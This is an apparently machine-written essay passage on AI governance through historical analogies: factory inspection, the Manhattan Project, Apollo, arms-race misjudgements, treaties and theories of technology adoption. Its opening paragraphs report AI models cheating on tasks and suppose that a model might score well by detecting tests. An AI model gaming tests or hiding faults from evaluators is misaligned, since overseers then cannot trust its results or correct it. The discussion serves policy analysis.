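More hopeful observers reply that today's systems fail often and visibly enough to learn from. In the 25 scenarios of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), models cheated on tasks at rates from 0.8% to 62.8%, so some developers have evidently found ways to reduce cheating. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked on ten measurable faults in small models, including deception, and reduced all ten.

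This is good evidence that developers can fix faults they can measure, but weaker evidence about faults that a model hides. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the 0.8% cheating rate, may be more honest, or it may be better at noticing when it is being tested. The score alone can't show which.

Mills are a better precedent here than boilers, because mill owners, unlike boilers, had aims and deceived inspectors. Parliament responded with visits at any hour, testimony under oath and surgeons whom the owners couldn't choose. AI developers could likewise test models without warning, examine their internal workings and protect employees who report problems. But a mill inspector was at least as clever as the owners and could easily guess what they wanted to hide. People who inspect a superintelligent AI may have neither advantage.

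## What the Manhattan Project and the space race teach

A government can also build a dangerous technology itself instead of inspecting the companies that build it. The United States did this with the atomic bomb, and many people who want a government programme for AI take the bomb or the moon landing as their model. Both came from crash programmes, which are state-funded efforts to reach one technical goal by a deadline. People also draw lessons from the rivalries that prompted these programmes, with Nazi Germany for the bomb and the Soviet Union for the moon landing.

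### How a crash programme works

President Roosevelt approved work on an atomic bomb in 1942 because scientists feared that Germany might build one. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. The Congressional Research Service report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* points out that each programme had one clear goal and one customer, the government. Neither the bomb nor the moon rocket had to make a profit.

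| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 |
| Goal reached | July 1945 | July 1969 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Staff at the peak | about 125,000 | over 400,000, including NASA's other work |

The Apollo cost is the full total from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, equal to about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The Manhattan Project staff figures come from the historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), and NASA's come from *Moonshot* (2023), by the economists Kantor and Whalley. Wellerstein estimates that the Manhattan Project hired almost half a million people before the end of the war, because so many quit or lost their jobs.

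American energy research is an example of a large government effort without a single goal or a single customer. After the oil crisis of 1973, the government wanted energy that was secure, affordable and clean, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Private buyers also had to want the results. Over 35 years the government spent more on this research than it had on the Manhattan Project, but most people consider it less successful. A state corporation that backed synthetic fuels closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again.

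A tight deadline makes it worth trying several technical routes at once. The bomb needed either plutonium or uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Lenfle (2011) reports in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium-235 by 1941. The project eventually used three and also made plutonium. In November 1942 its leaders decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-scale production.

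If each of $n$ routes has an independent chance $p$ of working in time, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each route independently has a 50% chance of working, three routes give an 87.5% chance that at least one works. A fourth adds about 6 percentage points and a fifth about 3. Economists at RAND who studied weapons research in the 1950s similarly concluded that there was little to gain beyond three or four routes. But Lenfle notes that routes can also be combined. By 1945 engineers were passing uranium through the separation plants in turn, so that each enriched it further.

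This approach is fast but expensive. The Manhattan Project cost about fifteen times the original estimate. Its spending included heavy-water plants built in case graphite didn't work in its reactors. Most of the money went on industry, not research. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein calculates that about 80% paid for the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4% for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

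AI companies already spend far more than either programme did. In 2026 alone, the four largest American spenders plan to invest more than twice Apollo's total cost. At their latest rate, they spend as much as the Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation, about every two weeks. Apollo looks larger as a share of the economy, equivalent to $641 billion in 2019 according to Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*. But a forecast in Tooze's *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026) puts spending on American AI infrastructure at an average of 3.6% of GDP a year until 2032, nine times the share either programme took in its peak year.

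AI development therefore doesn't lack money. A government programme could instead make rival developers share what they learn, as the teams working on uranium did. It could also fund work that customers don't pay for, such as safety research.

### What Apollo did for the economy

Supporters of new "moonshots" often say that Apollo made the whole American economy more productive. This is hard to test because NASA gave contracts to firms that were already good at what it needed, and those firms might have grown anyway.

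Kantor and Whalley found a way round this problem. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet spacecraft to work out which technologies space travel required, then searched American patents from before 1958 for similar ones. From the matches, they identified which industries in which counties had the right skills before the space race began. Soviet engineers' choice of technologies did not depend on which American firms were about to prosper. Kantor and Whalley then compared these industries' growth before and after the race began with growth in other industries and places. Their data cover 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

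Kantor and Whalley told the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that space industries grew by 35 to 50% in places with the right skills, relative to other places. But nearby firms in other industries gained almost nothing, and the contractors grew without becoming much more productive. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, reports that each dollar of space spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Government spending typically raises it by 60 to 80 cents. In their published study, Kantor and Whalley (2025) call the economic effects "only modest".

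Kantor's explanation is that NASA mostly combined existing technologies and sped up their development, rather than adding to basic knowledge. Much of what it bought, such as equipment for landing on the moon, was also too specialised to be useful to other businesses. Apollo's effects were not much larger in the early 1990s than in the 1960s, so there is little sign of a delay like the decades electricity took to raise productivity.

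NASA's spending may have had wider benefits that the study could not detect. NASA was an important early customer for integrated circuits, or chips, and if better chips helped every factory in the country equally, a comparison between counties would miss the gain. Kantor and Whalley also left out universities, NASA's own laboratories, other countries and everything outside manufacturing. Their results are good evidence against large local benefits but weaker evidence about the nation as a whole.

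Whalley concludes that a government should decide how much it values the mission itself and not count on benefits elsewhere. A state AI programme with a military goal could likewise produce a system that worked well but did little for hospitals or factories. The risk is smaller than with moon rockets, because a model that is good at military planning may also be good at ordinary planning. But secrecy could keep the model out of civilian use.

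### What rivalry did

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but Germany was hardly competing. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (Belfield and Ruhl, 2022), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that Hitler decided against a rapid effort in June 1942. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers. Wellerstein adds that German physicists were not far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to building the industry a bomb required.

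Americans then overestimated the Soviet Union twice. At a Moscow air display in 1955, Western observers counted more new long-range bombers than they expected, apparently because the same aircraft flew past more than once. The US Air Force predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds, and the United States built more bombers. U-2 spy flights showed that this "bomber gap" did not exist.

Claims followed that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union, leaving a "missile gap". *Sober assessment of hypersonic missile dangers needed not hyperbole*, an article on the campaigning website Progressive Hub, blames military officials, the arms industry and prominent Democratic senators for these claims. President Eisenhower resisted at first but then ordered more missiles. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United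 States, and that the Americans were well ahead.

The bomber and missile gaps suggest that governments should distrust estimates of a rival's strength from people who would profit from a build-up. Today those people include AI companies that warn about China while asking for lighter regulation or more electricity.

But a mistaken fear can still be reasonable. The Soviets did launch the first satellite and the first astronaut. In 1942 nobody in Washington knew what Hitler had decided, and even a small chance of a Nazi bomb justified a large effort. Belfield and Ruhl agree that American scientists were right to push for the project given the intelligence they had. The stronger criticism is that the project carried on after Allied investigators had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving for that reason.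 A government that starts a race because of a threat should therefore keep checking whether the threat is real, and decide in advance what it will do if it isn't.

Rivalry sped up the Apollo programme. Dreier (2026) writes in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win", whereas Artemis, its current moon programme, began as "a casual stroll". But support for Apollo faded quickly once the race was over. NASA's budget fell by more than half between 1965 and the mid-1970s, and the last Apollo crew left the moon in December 1972. If a country developed AI safety mainly to win a race, its funding might disappear just as quickly.

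### A Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a national AI project in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would decide which country was militarily dominant, and that start-ups could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies and should not control such a weapon. He also argued that a secure American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. He expected the government to run some form of project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts with existing companies.

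Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence to that of the atomic bomb. The presidential order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, which runs the mission, declared that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

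Despite this wording, the mission is closer to the energy research of the 1970s than to the Manhattan Project, because it has many goals and private companies supply much of the technology. It connects the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data so that researchers can use AI with them, and the order called for a list of at least 20 scientific challenges.

Aschenbrenner's version is a better match. Developing the most advanced AI, like making plutonium, takes a few enormous industrial sites that a government could guard, and a country that understands the science but lacks the equipment will struggle to keep up. But AI is easier to steal. Soviet spies obtained plans for the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and plants, which took about 600,000 people according to estimates Wellerstein has seen. A spy who copied a trained model would need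 only enough chips to run it. This strengthens the case for government security, but it also makes winning the race worth less if that security fails.

The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina set out the opposing case in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written in about 2019. They point out that physicists had worked out the principles of the bomb before the project began, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Nobody seems to understand them now either, but this has been less of an obstacle than Martin and Halina expected. Developers have built systems that prove famous conjectures, without fully understanding how those systems work. This lack of understanding now matters more for safety than for progress. Martin and Halina also thought that worldwide investment in AI might take several decades to match the cost of the Manhattan Project,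 but companies now spend far more than that every year.

The best objection to these comparisons is that AI has no finish line. When the first test bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, everyone there knew they had succeeded. AI researchers don't agree on a test for general intelligence, and a company that releases the best model can lose first place within months. Even the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only until the Soviet test of August 1949.

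Aschenbrenner can reply that AI which speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. If so, AI does have something like a finish line, although people may not recognise it until someone has crossed it. If software improvements soon slow down, or rivals can steal them, a crash programme would give only a temporary lead. The disagreement over a national project therefore depends largely on how far AI can keep speeding up improvements in its own software.

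AI also has many owners and civilian uses. In 1942 the US government could gather most of the relevant experts and keep their work secret, because nobody else was using the technology. Today the experts work for competing companies whose products have more than a billion users. A government could still take over the development of the most advanced models and leave the others on sale, but it would have to decide which AI abilities to allow the public to use.

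Martin and Halina accept one similarity between the Manhattan Project and a national AI project. In June 1945, a group of physicists at the University of Chicago warned in the Franck Report that using the bomb would set off an arms race, and urged the government not to use it in the war. The government dropped two bombs on Japanese cities that August. AI researchers who join a national project for the sake of safety should expect to have no more say over how the government uses their work than the physicists had.

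### Tooze's objections

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) rejects the comparison for another reason, arguing in *Against historic normalization* that AI differs from the bomb in its political economy. He writes that today's dangerous technology runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He credits a colleague with observing that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

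The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP at its peak, and investors didn't know it existed. By contrast, Tooze's *Concentration risk* quotes the International Monetary Fund's finding that seven technology companies made up 33% of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares. If a ban on further AI development halved their value, the index would fall by about a sixth even if no other share moved. A government that wanted to stop AI would therefore have to accept losses for millions of savers, which Roosevelt would not have faced if he had cancelled the Manhattan Project.

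This is a good argument against comparing AI with the Manhattan Project, but not against all historical comparisons. Stopping the railways in 1846 would have ruined many investors too. AI is new in combining the finances of a railway boom with dangers that people compare to those of the bomb, and one needs both episodes to see this.

Tooze also objects that familiar comparisons console people. The Allies defeated fascism, and the superpowers managed the nuclear arms race, so anyone who invokes these episodes implies that things will work out. He observes that people talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. He suspects people wouldn't use these stories so lightly if they had truly nightmarish endings.

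That is often true, but it is an objection to comforting comparisons rather than to history. There is no comfort in the horses that lost their work to lorries, or in the handloom weavers whose earnings fell by more than half. Someone who leaves Hiroshima out of the story of the Manhattan Project can correct the mistake by including it. Tooze's own claim that AI is radically new also depends on comparing it with what came before.

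A stronger version of the objection applies to every historical comparison. Nobody can compare AI with a disaster that killed everyone, because no one would be left to write about it. Even if the Cold War had carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, it would still most likely have ended without one, as it did. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that it will survive a new danger. This problem affects forecasts of extinction, but it does little to weaken comparisons of wages, investment or the spread of a technology, because the historical record includes many failures in those areas.

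### Agreements between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union also made agreements during the space race. In 1967, two years before the moon landing, both signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids countries to claim the moon as territory. Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, calls it a remarkable achievement and thinks its modest scope helped, because the countries did not wait until they could foresee every problem. The treaty contains little about space debris or the private companies that now launch most satellites.

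Harding concludes that rivals can agree on AI too. The treaty shows that countries can reach an agreement despite hostility, and that it helps to act early. But it required each side to give up only things it didn't badly want. Missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit, and neither country had any use for lunar territory. A limit on the most advanced AI would require its developers and their governments to give up far more.

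The agreements on AI so far have also required few concessions. American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI and nuclear weapons at several summits, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country had announced any wish to do otherwise.

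Britain is now seeking a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

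The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its members could probably agree on human control as a principle. They will find it harder to agree on what the principle forbids, for example whether a company may let AI run most of its research while a few people supervise. Independent checks would be the most valuable part of an agreement, because they would let each country see whether the others were keeping their promises.

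The superpowers first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after each had satellites that could count the other's launch sites. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing, so a limit on AI research would also need inspectors or monitoring equipment on site.

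## Whether countries gain more from inventing or from adopting

Racing to build a technology makes most sense if the country that gets it first gains the most. Political scientists disagree about whether countries have overtaken one another this way. Some think economic leadership goes to the country that dominates the newest industry. Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, thinks it goes to the country that puts new technology to the widest use, even if foreigners invented it.

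### Two theories

The older view is leading-sector theory, which George Modelski and William Thompson worked out in most detail. It holds that every few decades, inventions create an industry that grows far faster than the rest of the economy, as cotton textiles did around 1800. The country that pioneers the industry has a near-monopoly, so it earns high profits on exports and can afford more research and a stronger military. The advantage lasts until other countries learn to make the same goods. A government that believes this will pay for advanced research, train a small number of outstanding experts and try to stop its secrets from leaking.

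Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, concentrates on general-purpose technologies. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he argues that it is hard for one country to monopolise all the innovations in something as broad as electricity. The benefits come from using it in thousands of workplaces, and it takes decades to spread that far, so a few years' head start matters little. His theory is that the country with the best "skill infrastructure" gains most, meaning the colleges, courses and professional associations that teach ordinary engineers to use the technology. These also pass information between its makers and its users, which helps with the problem of motor makers and lathe makers each waiting for the other.

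Some arithmetic favours Ding. If an industry makes up a share $s$ of the economy, its productivity grows at rate $g_1$ and productivity elsewhere grows at $g_2$, national productivity grows at roughly

$$s\,g_1+(1-s)\,g_2.$$

An industry that makes up 2% of the economy and whose productivity grows 20% a year adds 0.4 percentage points to overall productivity growth. A technology that raises productivity growth by one point in the other 98% adds almost a full point. But this calculation leaves out military power and monopoly profits from exports, which are central to leading-sector theory.

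### Britain's mechanics

Leading-sector theory attributes Britain's rise to its dominance of new industries, above all cotton. Ding's favourite counterexample is Henry Cort's method of making wrought iron. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), he points out that iron goods were not a large share of British exports and earned Britain little monopoly profit. Cort's process affected growth only from about 1815, some thirty years after he introduced it, once cheap iron had led to precise machine-making and iron machinery in many trades. Ding attributes this spread to Britain's large class of mechanics and engineers and the associations that connected them to scientists and businessmen.

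The timing supports Ding, since British productivity grew slowly until about 1830. The 2026 patent study also supports him, because it attributes much of Britain's early advantage over France to easier access to technical knowledge. But his example of iron fits his argument better than cotton does. Cotton goods made up about half of Britain's exports by 1830, as leading-sector theory would expect. Some of the institutions he credits also came late. London's mechanics' institute, which gave evening lectures to working men, opened in 1823, when Britain was already well ahead. Apprenticeships explain the earlier period better, though cheap coal mattered too.

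### America, Germany and Japan

By 1900, German companies dominated synthetic dyes and other advanced chemicals. According to leading-sector theory, this should have made Germany the leading economy. Germany overtook Britain in industry, but the United States overtook both.

Ding credits machine tools, which let American manufacturers make standard, interchangeable parts. European countries were stronger in science and built very sophisticated machine tools of their own, but American firms used them in more industries. The same was true of basic chemical processes. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but taught them theory and left them poorly connected to its factories. The Morrill Act of 1862 funded American colleges to teach the "mechanic arts", and Ding says that the number of universities grew within a few decades from fewer than 20 to more than 100.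 (He presumably means those that taught engineering, since the country had far more colleges than that.)

This is good evidence that dominating chemicals wasn't enough. It's weaker evidence that engineering schools decided the outcome, because the United States also had about 50% more people than Germany, plentiful land and minerals, and a huge home market. Someone in 1890 might well have picked electricity as the general-purpose technology to watch. German firms were strong in it, and even in 1909 it drove less than a quarter of American factory machinery.

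Japan is Ding's best example. In the 1980s it led in consumer electronics and much of the chip industry, and many American officials and scholars expected it to take over economic leadership, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Japanese productivity grew as fast as American productivity in the industries that made information technology, but Japan fell far behind in the industries that used it intensively. A nationwide cause, such as an ageing population, can't easily account for that difference. The crash in Japan's property and share prices might explain some of the difference, because the crash probably hurt banks and shops more than electronics exporters.

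Because three cases are very few, Ding also ran a statistical test on a broader group of countries to see whether those with better training in software engineering made more use of computers. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews that the National Bureau of Asian Research published with Ding's reply, the political scientist Daniel Drezner counts the statistics as support for Ding's theory. But the test covers only the link between skills and adoption, so it can't show that adoption makes one great power overtake another. Causation could also run the other way, since a country that uses many computers has good reason to train programmers.

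### What the reviewers disputed

One reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had far fewer people. Ding replies that Japan's output per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. Those two figures must use different exchange rates, because Ding also says Japan had about half as many people, which at 85% of American output per head would make its economy only about 43% as large. So Kang has a point, although Japan's smaller population doesn't explain why it did so much better at making computers than at using them.

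Kang adds that because China has four times America's population, it needs only a quarter of America's output per head to match its total output. Ding puts China's economy at about 65% of America's, which implies output per head of about 16% of America's. However, Ding doesn't accept Kang's target, because he measures power by efficiency as well as size.

Drezner mainly objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. Ding answers that economists have begun to measure how general a technology is early on, for example by counting how many fields of patents use its vocabulary. In the China Leadership Monitor interview, he also offered a simpler test, arguing that AI is more general than electric cars because advances in AI are changing electric cars but not the reverse.

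Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, make a similar complaint about institutions. Ding doesn't specify in advance what good skill infrastructure looks like, so any country that adopted a technology widely can be credited with it afterwards. He concedes that its form has changed, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but says its function has stayed the same. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a forecaster needs to recognise the right institutions before they have worked.

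Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics", arguing that few leaders will spend money on a payoff that is decades away. Ding replies in part that his job was to find the answer, and that acting on it is up to leaders. He does suggest one political difficulty, which is that the benefits of wide adoption are spread thinly over many industries, whereas support for one industry creates a compact group of winners.

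The historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. This is a serious practical problem with AI, because American surveys of businesses differ so widely that a careless comparison with China could produce almost any result.

### The United States and China in 2026

The United States has a large lead in computing:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2026 | 56 gigawatts | over 24 gigawatts |
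| A leading AI site, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | Colossus 2, about 1.1 million | Huawei's Horinger site, about 81,000 |
| Computing power produced by the main chip designer | Nvidia, about 25 times Huawei's | Huawei |

The figures for data-centre capacity come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which notes that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. The comparison of chip designers comes from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The comparison somewhat overstates the gap between the countries, because Nvidia sells chips worldwide and Huawei isn't China's only supplier.

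In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate roughly how much heat the buildings can remove, and so how much power the chips inside can use. They then used Huawei's sales to infer that the site probably held about 105,000 of its 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Their 90% confidence interval for the site's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is only an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

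China is short of chips and of the fast memory they need, largely because of American export controls. Electricity isn't the obstacle, since *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of the country's power supply. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per unit of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold, which would cancel much of China's gain. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has dropped plans to sell its AI chips worldwide for now because it can't meet demand at home.

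Ding regards the export controls as a leading-sector policy and a mistake. Britain tried something similar, banning the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of many machines until 1843, but it didn't work for long. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, left for America in 1789 and built Arkwright's machines there from memory. Nobody could build a chip factory that way, however. Running AI models also takes chips, so a shortage slows adoption as well as invention. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up that year but that America's larger stock of chips would give it an advantage in transforming its economy. Slowing adoption seems a stronger argument for the controls than keeping inventions secret.

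The gap in models is much smaller. China's best models are some months behind America's, and many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to train new ones. Open models make monopoly profits harder to earn, because customers won't pay much for a task that a free model does almost as well. But they also make adoption cheaper everywhere, so an American factory can benefit from a Chinese model as much as a Chinese factory can.

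In August 2025 China's State Council called for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Ding doubts that such orders work well for general-purpose technologies. Central planning can build high-speed railways, but small firms adopt a tool when it is profitable, and a government that sets technical standards too early may lock in outdated ones. According to the abstract of a 2023 paper listed on Ding's *Research* page, China is far from being a scientific and technological superpower once its adoption of innovations is given due weight. That judgement predates the State Council's targets and the spread of chatbots. ByteDance's Doubao now has 345 million monthly users, about a quarter of China's population, though this is little evidence of how widely factories use AI.

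American firms could also adopt much more AI. A Census Bureau survey in 2018 found that 3% of them were adopting it, compared with about 18% in a survey at the end of 2025, although the two surveys asked different questions.

In his book, Ding judged the United States better placed than China on skills. One reason he gave in 2022 was that an unusually high share of American AI research came from universities and companies working together. China trains several times as many engineers, but Germany's experience suggests that having more engineers isn't enough. Ding also warns that turning away Chinese students would shrink America's supply of AI engineers. It is unclear how much longer these differences in skills will matter, because if AI agents can connect a model to a factory's machines and records, a country may need fewer engineers to adopt AI and more chips to run the agents.

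### If a small lead compounds

Ding told Stanford HAI that AI might take four decades to affect national productivity growth, which would put the effect in the 2050s. The strongest reason to doubt that any country has that long is the feedback loops that Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought describe, in which AI improves itself and robots build more robots.

If one country is six months ahead of another in AI, and the efficiency of AI software triples every year, the leader's software is about 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. If AI research speeds up until efficiency rises a thousandfold in a year, the same lead makes it about 32 times as efficient. The leader could then use its better AI to lengthen the lead. It would also have less need for a broad base of engineers, because AI could do their work. And it could keep its best models for its own industries.

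Robots alone wouldn't have this effect. If their number doubles every year in both countries, a six-month lead leaves the leader with 1.4 times as many, and that ratio stays the same. It grows only if the leader's robots multiply faster. If the two countries start with equal numbers, and the leader's robots double every year while the follower's double every two years, the leader has 32 times as many after ten years. The country whose robots multiply faster might not be the one with the best software. China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year and can build power stations quickly.

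Wei and Solingen ask in their review whether AI is a special case because it could spread by replicating itself. If so, invention and adoption would be hard to separate, since a model that can install itself in a company's systems spreads without waiting for the company's engineers. But a compounding lead, like the lead from a crash programme, would disappear if rivals could steal or copy the models. This is a serious weakness in the argument when rivals are only months behind.

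Ding's theory would gain support if productivity rose most in the countries whose ordinary firms used AI most, regardless of who made the models. Economists could repeat the Japanese comparison, looking separately at industries that make AI and those that use it. Leading-sector theory would gain support if most of the national gain came from the AI companies' own profits and exports, and if that gain shrank as foreign rivals caught up. The AI companies would have to grow a great deal for this to happen, since Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were only about 0.2% of American output.

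The main indicator of a compounding lead is how many months the follower is behind. If that gap grows while AI progress is speeding up, waiting to adopt other people's inventions will start to look like a poor strategy. The gap is hard to measure from outside because the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell.
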